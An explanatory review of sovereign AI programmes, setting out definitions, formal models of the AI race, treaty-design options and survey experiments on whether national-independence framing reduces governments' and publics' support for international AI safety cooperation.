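# National sovereignty in government frontier AI programmes and the willingness to join international safety arrangements

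## What sovereign AI means and what governments are asked to join

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state can build, run or govern without another state's permission. The idea comes from digital sovereignty, the older claim that national governments should control the digital technology their societies depend on. It spread after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments responded with regulation, but many also began building AI. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes how some paid for models in their national languages and others bought supercomputers.

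The same governments now face requests to cooperate on the dangers of the most capable systems, through joint statements, shared testing and perhaps one day treaties with inspectors. It is still unclear whether the wish for independence hinders that cooperation, and the question is easy to muddle because most of its terms have several meanings.

### Models, compute and the stack

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to do many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, uses roughly this definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists other definitions, some of which also require a capacity for severe harm to public safety, while others are based on the amount of computation used in training. It also includes the view that the term is hype.

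For the computation test, a Californian law of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations in training. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that, on published estimates, neither Mistral AI in France nor Cohere in Canada had trained a model that large by July 2026. These are two of the best-known AI developers outside the United States and China. A government can therefore spend a great deal on sovereign AI without owning a frontier model by that test.

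Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is very unevenly spread. The United States hosts around 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), and only 32 countries have any data centres built for AI.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. This matters a lot for sovereignty because a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can end that access within hours, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Chavez found that most government-backed models were open, meaning that their weights were published. Open models can serve a policy of control because any country that loses access to a closed model can use an open one instead.

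The AI stack is the set of layers an AI system needs: energy, chips, data centres, data, models, talent and applications. The list of layers varies between papers. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) has eight, including cybersecurity and, more surprisingly, AI-safety frameworks.

### The four-pillar account

A compact account of what a state might be sovereign over comes from Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, two researchers at the consulting firm Accenture. They name four pillars: data, compute, models and norms. Sovereignty in their account is a matter of degree, and they give it a formula:

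S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Each pillar gets a score between 0 and 1, and the weights w, which add up to 1, express how much the government cares about each pillar. Spending raises the scores with diminishing returns. The data score is D = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. The scores for compute (C) and norms work the same way. The score for models gets a bonus proportional to D times C, so a country with many chips but no usable data gains little from the chips.

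The government also chooses its openness, O, from 0 (autarky) to 1 (highly networked). Openness covers joint research, open models and cross-border cloud services. It brings benefits that tail off and a risk of exposure that grows steadily, and the government maximises

W = αS + (1 − α)·g·ln(1 + kO) − λpO

where α is the weight on sovereignty, g and k set the size of the benefits, p is the cost of exposure and λ the government's sensitivity to it. Solving for the best level of openness gives O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, so long as that falls between 0 and 1. The more a government cares about sovereignty, the less open it chooses to be.

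The model assumes a trade-off by weighting one term α and the other 1 − α, so it does not answer the question about cooperation. Openness does not appear in S, so a joint project that gave a country much better models would add nothing to its sovereignty score, and no term represents a safety agreement. Singh and Sengupta built the model to help governments divide a budget, and they conclude in favour of managed interdependence over isolation.

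Sources disagree about what the fourth pillar, norms, covers. Singh and Sengupta define norms as local languages, values and cultural priorities. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines them as regulatory standards, safety protocols and ethical guidelines, which is close to Belli's inclusion of safety frameworks in the stack. If sovereignty includes sole control of safety protocols, every international safety rule reduces it by definition. An agreement to test models for help with bioweapons would hardly affect a state's control over norms that cover only language and culture.

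### How much control is enough

In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) distinguishes strong AI sovereignty, in which the entire AI stack is domestic, from weak AI sovereignty, in which trusted allies control part of it. Strong sovereignty is largely theoretical. Singh and Sengupta note that the United States imports critical minerals for its chips, China relies on American semiconductor technology, and the European Union relies on American cloud companies. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude that a full domestic stack is infeasible for almost every country.

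A data centre on home soil may still be operated by a foreign company. *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a study of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of them, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of all the investment and 56 per cent of the investment in AI.

Another distinction, between operational and supply independence, does not correspond to Frazier's. Operational independence is the ability to use a system without another state's consent, even if that state supplied it. Supply independence is the ability to make, maintain and replace the system without foreign suppliers. A government that downloads the weights of a foreign model and runs them on chips it already owns has operational independence, because nobody abroad can switch the model off. It lacks supply independence because it cannot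 train a successor or replace the chips when they wear out. A government that rents a model from a close ally has neither kind of independence, though it may still count as sovereign in Frazier's weak sense.

The European Union is trying to write such gradations into law. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of assurance for the cloud services that public bodies buy. According to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), Level 1 requires providers to store and process data within the EU. Level 2 adds demonstrated independence from third countries and a transparent software supply chain. Level 3 requires European ownership and control, although the Commission can recognise foreign providers, and Level 4 requires full control of the software supply chain. Levels 2 and 3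 mostly concern operational independence, while Level 4 approaches supply independence, at least for software. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* (2026) reports that the Commission expects about 70 per cent of existing public-sector workloads to need only Level 1, and 1 per cent of public services to need Level 4. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text.

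Some writers reject ownership as the measure of a state's sovereignty. The Tony Blair Institute defines sovereignty as agency and choice, meaning real options among suppliers and some fallback capacity if access fails. The EU's research centre partly shares this view. Its definition, quoted in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), is strategic independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks". A shared programme could make a country more sovereign under these definitions because it adds an option, but it can only make the country less sovereign under Frazier's strong definition.

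### The frame and the interest behind it

Belli observes that governments frequently invoke sovereignty to justify public investment and regulation, but often fail to explain how they would achieve it. This sovereignty framing presents a policy choice as a matter of national independence, so that loss of control counts for more than other drawbacks. A minister can defend a national supercomputer, for example, as help for university researchers, support for local companies or insurance against being cut off from foreign computing, and all of these may be true. Once the minister defends it as a means to independence, a foreign partner willing to pay half the cost starts to look like a problem.

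Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, presented the June 2026 proposals as a matter of "making our own choices" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*). The New Indian Express' *India's AI power play* quotes business leaders speaking in similar terms. Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, warns that India "cannot afford to rent intelligence", and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, speaks of the need to hold the "on-and-off button". Mensch has an obvious stake in the matter because Mistral sells AI models. The Tony Blair Institute describes foreign technology firms marketing "sovereignty as a service".

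Tanner and colleagues identify four interests behind sovereign AI: national security and resilience, economic competitiveness, the protection of language and culture, and influence over international rules. They also warn that sovereignty rhetoric can serve as cover for surveillance and censorship. The Atlantic Council's *Sovereign remedies* stresses that different goals call for different amounts of domestic control. A model can work well in Thai, for example, without running on chips made in Thailand. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) draws on earlier research showing that broad appeals to sovereignty can support incompatible policies, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) finds the same pattern in the longer history of the concept.

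One of the four interests even favours cooperation, because a government that builds a national model to gain a seat in international talks on AI has to attend them. Chavez suggests that a national model can earn a country such a seat.

This makes the effect of the sovereignty framing hard to isolate. A government with good reason to fear a cut-off will probably both talk about sovereignty and build AI at home, and the talk may have no effect. The sudden American withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026 was a concrete example of such a cut-off. Showing that the framing itself matters would require comparing governments, or at least people, who have the same interests but heard the choice described differently.

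### What joining would cost

International commitments on AI vary widely in how much freedom of action a state gives up by accepting an outside rule, inspector or shared decision. Four levels of commitment cover most of the range.

Declarations require the least of governments. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 signatories including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. It is not binding, though a signatory that ignores it risks some embarrassment. It also creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI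 models* (2026).

States give up a little more when they join shared testing and incident reporting. They let outside experts evaluate models, or tell one another when an AI system fails or someone misuses it. They lose some commercial and perhaps military secrecy but still decide what to do about the results. Many have yet to impose such duties at home. Of the provisions Schwab and colleagues mapped in twenty jurisdictions, only 22 per cent are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty obliges developers to have their models evaluated.

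Under shared development, several states pay for, govern and use one model or programme. No partner can decide alone what to train, where to put the chips or who may use the result. Shared development belongs on the scale because governments that join give up control. It is not in itself a safety arrangement, since a jointly owned model can be as dangerous as a national one.

The most demanding commitments are binding limits with verification. A state promises not to train or release certain systems, and others check compliance through inspection, monitoring or technical measurement. Frazier favours agreements that trade access to technology for transparency, but accepts that they mean surrendering some domestic control. Such agreements would need regular inspections and real consequences for cheating, and Frazier would also offer preferential access to advanced chips as a reward.

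This order is only rough, because how much each arrangement constrains a state varies from state to state. If a middle power (a state with real economic or technical weight that is neither the United States nor China) has no frontier developer, a cap on frontier training takes away almost nothing it can do today, and a joint programme with its neighbours might well constrain it more. The cap would start to constrain it if its sovereign AI programme succeeded.

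### Two questions

Sovereignty framing might lead a government to build alone when it could have built with others, and it might also lead it to refuse safety rules. A government can do either without the other, though people often conflate the two. Singapore pays for its own family of language models and also signed the September call. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said it signed because AI risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Conversely, a group of allies could build a model together and refuse to let anyone else inspect it.

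A declaration requires little of the governments that sign it, so a government's willingness to sign one, as Singapore did, is poor evidence that it would admit inspectors. Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions, and they have different weaknesses.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How talk of independence could change a government's choice | Cannot tell whether it does |
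| Surveys and survey experiments | Whether the wording alone moves opinion, with the facts held fixed | Respondents do not negotiate treaties |
| Past programmes in aircraft, satellite navigation, nuclear weapons and supercomputers | What governments did over decades, with real money and real inspectors | Frame and interest are hard to separate, and hardware may be a poor guide to software |
| The American withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026 | How governments reacted to an actual loss of access | A single recent event, which changed interests as well as talk |
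| The record of who builds and who joins | Whether governments that build their own AI also stay out of safety arrangements | Shows correlation only, and signing a declaration costs little |

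## How talk of national independence could change a government's choice

A binding agreement reduces a government's freedom to act alone, a loss political scientists call a sovereignty cost. The loss is greater when an outside body has the power to interpret the rules or inspect compliance. Governments usually feel it more in national security than in technical matters such as product standards, which is one reason they often settle for vague or non-binding texts. AI involves both areas. A shared method for testing chatbots looks like a technical matter, while a limit on training the most capable models looks like arms control.

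Talk of national independence could increase what a government gives up by joining an international safety arrangement, or make that loss harder to accept, in several ways. But the capacity a government builds in the name of independence could also reduce the loss.

### Giving more weight to lost control

After years of speeches about national independence, a government may give more weight to the control it would lose by joining a safety agreement, even though neither the agreement nor the danger it addresses has changed.

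Whether an agreement reduces sovereignty at all depends on the meaning of the word. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguishes four:

- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border.
- Domestic sovereignty is effective authority inside the country.
- Vattelian sovereignty, named after an eighteenth-century jurist, is the exclusion of outside authorities.
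- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an equal that can make treaties.

A country can have some kinds of sovereignty without the others, and can trade one for another. Members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty to sign treaties that created a common court, and so gave up some of their Vattelian sovereignty.

Foreign inspectors in a national data centre would reduce Vattelian sovereignty in the same way. An agreement to share warnings of AI-assisted cyberattacks might increase interdependence sovereignty, because the government would learn of threats from abroad sooner. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* traces all four kinds of sovereignty in AI policy. Its example of legal sovereignty is Singapore and Rwanda's guide to AI for small states, in which small countries gain sovereignty by forming coalitions. Talk of sovereignty therefore discourages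 governments from joining safety arrangements mainly when people take it to mean excluding outsiders.

International agreements may also take less sovereignty from states than critics believe. Hathaway (2008) describes a group of legal scholars, the "New Sovereigntists", who object that these agreements give too much power to foreign states and organisations. Hathaway argues that they overstate the loss.

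There would be reason to doubt that talk of independence changes a government's choice if people gave the same answer when asked about an agreement, whether or not its description mentioned independence. The same would be true if the governments that talk most about sovereignty accepted the same constraints as similar governments that rarely mention it.

### Promises and lobbies

A minister who has promised voters that no foreigner will control the country's AI gives opponents an easy way to attack any later treaty. American conservatives made a similar attack in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation alongside two Chinese scientists. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that they accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

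The same article also contains a good counterexample. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. At about the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, led by Bessent. His tough public language had evidently not ruled out talks, though a government gives up much less by holding talks than by signing a treaty.

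Promises of independence are often vague enough that a government can compromise without breaking them. "Control" can mean a domestic data centre, or merely the right to leave an agreement. A public promise can also help a negotiator, who can point to angry voters at home when asking for better terms. If governments that had made explicit promises admitted inspectors and lost no political support, the argument that such promises make governments less willing to join safety arrangements would be very weak.

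Public funding also gives those who benefit from it a reason to want it to continue. Frazier cites Siam AI in Thailand and Naver in South Korea, which regard AI sovereignty as a business necessity and have sought state support for it. A ministry that runs a national computing programme likewise has staff and a budget to defend.

These lobbies have the clearest reason to oppose shared development, since foreign companies would get part of the work. A safety rule threatens them only if it slows their models down or exposes their secrets. A company that already tests carefully might welcome a rule that makes its competitors do the same. Lobbying therefore seems more likely to keep a country building alone than to keep it out of a testing agreement. Evidence that subsidised companies had asked for joint programmes, or that governments routinely overruled their lobbying, would weaken this conclusion.

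### Rivals that respond in kind

Frazier worries most that defensive policies will produce the hostility they are meant to guard against. Late in the Biden administration, the United States issued a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners had nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips, most of the world faced caps, and some 25 adversaries could buy almost none. The rule gave countries that had been content to rely on American chips a reason to want their own supply.

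In Frazier's account, this pursuit of strong sovereignty makes centralised control of AI more likely. Governments cite national security as a reason to steer development through approved institutions, and the high cost of infrastructure favours large state-backed organisations or partnerships with close ties to defence. Military uses then get a disproportionate share of the money, research moves into classified programmes, and cooperation shrinks. Frazier calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy because each country ends up facing the adversarial world it feared.

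International relations scholars call this pattern the security dilemma. When one state acts to defend itself, others feel less safe and respond. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why AI could make the dilemma worse. Outsiders can count planes and missiles, but they can measure AI capabilities only imprecisely, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

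Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Transformer notes that China's main plan for AI focuses on spreading applications through industry and never mentions artificial general intelligence. This is some evidence against the spiral, because American officials and executives have talked about a race with China for years. The talk may still have done some damage, though the evidence for this is one person's remark. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

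Most sovereign AI programmes would not alarm other countries. A language model funded by the Thai government does not threaten Vietnam, for example. The argument therefore applies much better to the United States and China than to middle powers.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could slow the spiral by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents that define how a developer wants its AI to behave. The models would then refuse to help violate that sovereignty. But training does not always produce the intended behaviour, and foreign governments would have to trust that the United States had no version without the rule.

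### Two models of the race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to ask when self-interest alone would lead a state to pause. Two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. If either state loses control of the technology, both suffer a cost C, which can be greater than 1. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing that catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none.

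When both make the same choice, the Frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a state that has paused multiplies the odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both choose the same. Pausing is then the best reply to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1

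and the best reply to a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1.

For two evenly matched states (q = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1, the two thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, a race is the only stable outcome, even if both states accept that it may end in catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Preemption", because each state fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the gap between the states is large enough, there is also a case called "Subversion", in which the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races to catch up.

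The model has no variable for talk of national independence, but such talk could raise W, the winner's advantage as leaders see it, if it leads them to view second place as subordination to a foreign power. With W at 0.7, the lower threshold is only about 0.8, so two states that put the harm from a catastrophe at 1.2 could sustain a pause. With W at 1, the same two states would race.

The "moratorium" in the model resembles slow and careful development more than a ban, because the formulas still give one state a safe win when both pause. The model assumes that the states agree on C and play only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. They take the 15 per cent risk from surveys of experts, whose estimates vary widely. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

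They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his new term in 2025. The model is in any case of little use for a middle power with no prospect of winning such a race.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, use system dynamics, a method for tracing how quantities build up and affect one another over time. In their model, growing use of AI exposes a shortage of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. The shortage prompts investment, but new capacity takes time to build, and some kinds take longer than others, so a country may own chips that it lacks the electricity to run. Foreign models, infrastructure and workers allow growth to continue past the domestic limits.

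In the model, an arms race begins if leaders focus on how their AI power compares with an adversary's. Each side then expands its own resources and tries to damage the other's through anything from economic pressure to attacks on data centres. Clancy and Naugle point to the Iranian strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

They treat all AI as one capability, "agentic AI", meaning systems that pursue complex goals autonomously. They assume that it becomes an instrument of national power over which states compete, and that states may use diplomatic, economic and military measures to control access to it. Because the model assumes competition, it cannot show that the pursuit of independence causes competition. The model is also only a diagram so far, with no simulation run, and it does not include safety agreements. They do accept that some countries will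 use an ally's AI instead of pursuing AI sovereignty.

The proposed measure of AI sovereignty is the domestic share of a country's AI computing power, with a similar ratio for frontier models. A country could raise its score to 100 per cent by giving up all its foreign computing, even though it would then have less computing power than before.

### How building at home could make joining easier

A government with its own AI has less to fear from losing access to foreign systems. One that rents all its AI from abroad may worry that a new agreement will give its suppliers more power over it. If it has even a modest system of its own, it can sign and still keep essential services running if a dispute with its partners cuts off that access.

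Capacity also gives a government something to bargain with. A country with a frontier developer can offer restraint, test results or access to its data centres in return for similar concessions.

A national AI programme also gives a government experts who understand the evidence of whether other states are complying with an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews and a review of earlier research, warns that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. Verification could create that trust, but a government without its own experts would have to take somebody else's word for the results.

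The history of oil offers a parallel. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* recounts how new contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing countries more formal ownership and control. But countries that could not scrutinise the companies' work had little more than token authority over them. The parallel is loose, since AI companies come to sell a resource rather than extract one, but governments need domestic expertise in much the same way.

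Independence could also make a government less willing to join an agreement, because a country that no longer fears a cut-off may be comfortable outside one. It may prefer to keep its frontier programme rather than use it in bargaining, and its best experts may work for the company that a rule would restrict. If governments generally became less willing to accept inspection as their own AI improved, the optimistic view would be wrong.

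### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and only show how the effects combine. A state joins a safety agreement if

B > w × (r + d)

where B is the safety benefit, r is the control that the rules themselves take away, d is the loss it fears from depending on others, and w is the weight it places on control.

| Situation | B | r | d | w | Weighted cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
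| Testing agreement, before the framing | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Join |
| Same agreement, after the framing | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | Refuse |
| Same agreement, with domestic capacity | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | Join |
| Cap on frontier training, with domestic capacity | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | Refuse |

The framing changes the state's choice once w passes 1.5. Domestic capacity then halves the feared loss from dependence, and w would have to reach 2.4 before the state refused again. A cap on training is different because it would restrict the frontier programme the state now has.

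Shared development needs a separate calculation, in which B is the value of a better or cheaper joint model. Domestic capacity reduces B because the state needs its partners less. If B fell from 6 to 4, the state in the third row would refuse a joint programme but still join the testing agreement.

A speech can raise w quickly, but a data centre that would reduce d takes years to build. A sovereign AI programme might therefore make a government harder to negotiate with at first and easier later.

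### Whether the words matter

All of this assumes that w actually changes. The rival explanation is that governments build AI for money or security and talk about independence afterwards. Krasner argues in *Sovereignty* that rulers have generally cared much more about staying in power than about abstract principles. Leaders endorse a norm and break it when that suits them, which Krasner calls "organized hypocrisy". On this view, a minister's speeches about sovereignty would be a very poor guide to which treaties the minister will sign.

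American policy gives this explanation some support. According to Transformer, the Biden administration used the race with China to justify restricting chip exports. The Trump administration cited the same race but drew largely the opposite conclusion, arguing that America wins when the world runs on American technology. Since the race was used to justify both policies, it can hardly have determined either one. It may still have narrowed the choice, because both policies aimed to beat China rather than build AI with it.

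Companies supplied much of the language. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* draws on earlier research that identifies Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as one of the first and main promoters of "sovereign AI". Nvidia defines the term as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, and Clancy and Naugle cite an Nvidia blog post for their definition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "every country needs sovereign AI", and the company works with more than ten governments on such projects. It has also lobbied Japan to generate more electricity for AI.

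Some of the AI products and services that companies sell as "sovereign" leave the buyer dependent on the seller. Amazon and Microsoft offer "sovereign" clouds to European customers, and a French minister has complained of "sovereignty-washing". OpenAI promotes its data centre project in Norway as sovereign AI. These companies want governments to keep buying, which gives them no obvious reason to oppose safety agreements.

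The link to safety rules is clearer in American talk of a race with China, which is similar to sovereignty framing but more hostile. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign against a Californian bill on safety testing, warning that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the American AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AI project and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer has a stake in this debate, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is one of the groups that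 the article says influenced Biden's policy.

The framing can be effective even when the motives behind it are commercial. Companies presumably pay for advertisements about China because they expect them to work. But they also hire lobbyists and donate to campaigns, so when they defeat a regulation, it is hard to tell from the result alone whether the advertisements or the lobbying and donations were responsible.

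### Writing treaties that cost less sovereignty

Diplomats can write agreements that take less control away from governments, even if they can do little about how much governments value it. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, treat the differences between international agreements as deliberate answers to particular problems. One such problem for AI is that governments may soon change their minds about the risks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that signatories will therefore probably want a plausible way out, and that they are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty.

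An exit clause makes the loss of control temporary and gives a minister who promised independence a decent answer to critics, since the country can always leave. But a state that has kept its chips could start a forbidden training run the day after it leaves, so a short notice period gives the other members little protection. Lengthening it would protect them better but bring back much of the loss of control.

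A treaty can instead expire after a few years unless its members renew it, which lets them learn before committing again. Or it can loosen its limits once a condition is met, such as enough progress in safety research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that a condition clear enough for everyone to verify will usually be a crude measure of whether the danger has passed.

Reciprocity also limits how much independence a state gives up. Krasner distinguishes conventions, such as human rights accords, which bind a state whatever the others do, from contracts, which bind it only while the others comply. A contract to limit AI training would free a state as soon as its rivals cheated. The state would need a way to detect cheating, so inspections would still be necessary.

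Governments are tempted to leave inspectors out of an agreement. Guzman (2003) lists monitoring and mandatory dispute resolution among the tools that make a commitment credible by increasing what a state loses if it breaks it, and observes that states often do without them. In the worked example, a cap on training without inspectors might reduce r from 2.5 to 1, which would lower the weighted cost to 5. If the weaker agreement were also worth only 4 in safety, the state would still refuse.

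Frazier's proposed exchange of technology for transparency would let countries choose how far to go. Sharing basic research infrastructure and harmless data would be the default, and the first agreements could be between two close allies. Under Frazier's less ambitious proposal, each government would put a fixed share of its military AI budget, perhaps 5 per cent, into an independent domestic institute working on health, climate and education. Governments could do this without signing a treaty or giving up any control. The institutes might later share some of their work, but they would not limit what their governments' military programmes could build.

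## What surveys and survey experiments show

Survey experiments can test whether talk of independence makes ordinary people value control more. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a text, then compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the text.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how "sovereign AI" wording affects support for an international safety agreement. The nearest evidence comes from experiments about courts, vaccines and trade bodies, and from surveys about AI that don't vary the wording on sovereignty.

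### Leaving organisations in the national interest

Four experiments in 2018 and 2020 examined American respondents' opinions on leaving international organisations. All four were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Only two varied the justification for leaving.

In the 2018 experiment, 862 people read about an unnamed economic organisation in which the United States had tried and failed to improve its trade position. A control group of 198 read no reason for leaving. The others read that, according to analysts, the organisation had reduced national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Support for withdrawal was 12 per cent in the control group and 25 per cent among the rest, and the reason given made little difference. On the five-point answer scale, the shift was 0.35 points, or 31 per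 cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers were). Because the control group was small, the true increase could plausibly be from about 7 to 19 percentage points.

Support doubled, but this is weaker evidence about framing than it looks, because the experiment changed the facts as well as the language. If analysts say that an organisation has reduced national security, anyone who believes them has a new reason to leave.

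The 2020 experiment came closer to doing so. Its 2,826 respondents read a speech by an imaginary presidential candidate who boasts of having pulled the country out of NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. One group also read that these bodies do not advance American national interests. Approval in that group was about 0.15 points higher on a four-point scale, or roughly 6 per cent. Independents accounted for the difference, while approval among Republicans and Democrats did not change significantly.

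Another group read a deliberately dull reason, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. The appeal to national interests had a clearly larger effect than this reason on only one of four questions, so part of its effect may come from giving any reason at all.

The remaining two experiments asked people to choose between imaginary candidates. Republicans were about 5 per cent more supportive of candidates who wanted to leave imperfect organisations, and Democrats were 6 to 10 per cent less supportive. Overall, 65 per cent of respondents preferred to stay in such organisations. These answers may be out of date. Just Security, a website on law and foreign policy, lists the World Health Organization, UNESCO and the Paris climate accords among more recent American withdrawals.

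Leaving an international organisation also differs from refusing to join one, because people tend to dislike giving up what they already have. This works in favour of existing organisations. A future AI treaty would lack this advantage, so an appeal to national interests might harm it more.

### Courts and vaccines

Experiments on the International Criminal Court are closer to the question about AI because they deal with joining and accepting an outside authority. *Home-State Interest, Nationalism, and the Legitimacy of the International Criminal Court* (2021) reports a preregistered experiment on a nationally representative British sample. People's views on whether the court served Britain's interests strongly affected how legitimate they considered it, and the size of this effect depended on how nationalist they were. The treatment here also concerned what an institution does for the country,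 not whether foreigners should have authority over it. An AI inspectorate might gain support in Britain by catching other countries' violations, even among people who dislike foreign inspectors in principle.

*Human Rights versus National Interests* tested how opposing arguments affected Americans' support for joining the International Criminal Court. Arguments about national interests lowered support, and arguments about human rights raised it. People who read both took more moderate positions but still differed from the control group. Americans were less hostile to the court than the Trump administration was, though support for it was far from unanimous, according to Good Authority's *The Trump administration opposes the International Criminal Court. Do Americans agree?* (2019).

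The most useful comparison for shared development comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Avdagic and Sedelmeier's *Issue framing, political identities, and public support for multilateral vaccine cooperation* (2023) reports a survey of 4,144 people in Britain about COVAX, a scheme for buying vaccines jointly and sharing them among countries. The survey took place in September 2020, before Britain had approved any vaccine. Everyone read a neutral description of COVAX. One group then read an argument for "vaccine nationalism", which was that direct contracts with manufacturers would quickly secure doses for everyone in Britain and that the country should do this before helping others. Another group read that COVAX would reduce the risk of backing a failed vaccine and help trade recover. A third read both arguments, and a control group read neither.

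The nationalist argument reduced support for COVAX by about 15 percentage points. The cooperative argument on its own had no effect. Among people who read both, support was almost 10 points lower than in the control group, so the cooperative argument offset only about a third of the drop. These figures exclude people who did not know or who opposed relying on vaccination. The nationalist argument reduced support by 22 points among people who identified with leaving the European Union and by 13 points among those who identified with remaining.

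Avdagic and Sedelmeier attribute the result to people's preference for their own group and for quick results in a crisis. They also concede that the cooperative argument could raise support only to a limited extent, because most of the control group already supported COVAX.

This is fairly good evidence that a call to put the nation first can reduce support for a joint programme. But the nationalist argument included a concrete promise that everyone who wanted a vaccine would get one, and sooner. A minister who proposes a national language model can rarely offer voters anything so valuable, so the effect would probably be smaller. The experiment is also weak evidence about support for safety rules, because COVAX was a joint purchasing scheme and did not restrict what Britain could do at home.

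Arguments for cooperation sometimes work. In another British experiment, *Defending the European Court of Human Rights*, information about the court's reliability increased support for it. Supporters of an AI agreement might win more support by explaining why its inspectors can be trusted than by praising cooperation in general.

### Messages about an AI arms race

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes an early experiment on how Americans respond to talk of an AI race with China. Respondents read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a national security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third also warned of war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking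 on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first called for more investment in military AI, even if it made the race worse. The second called for cooperation with China, possibly including common safety standards, even if the United States gave up some of its advantages.

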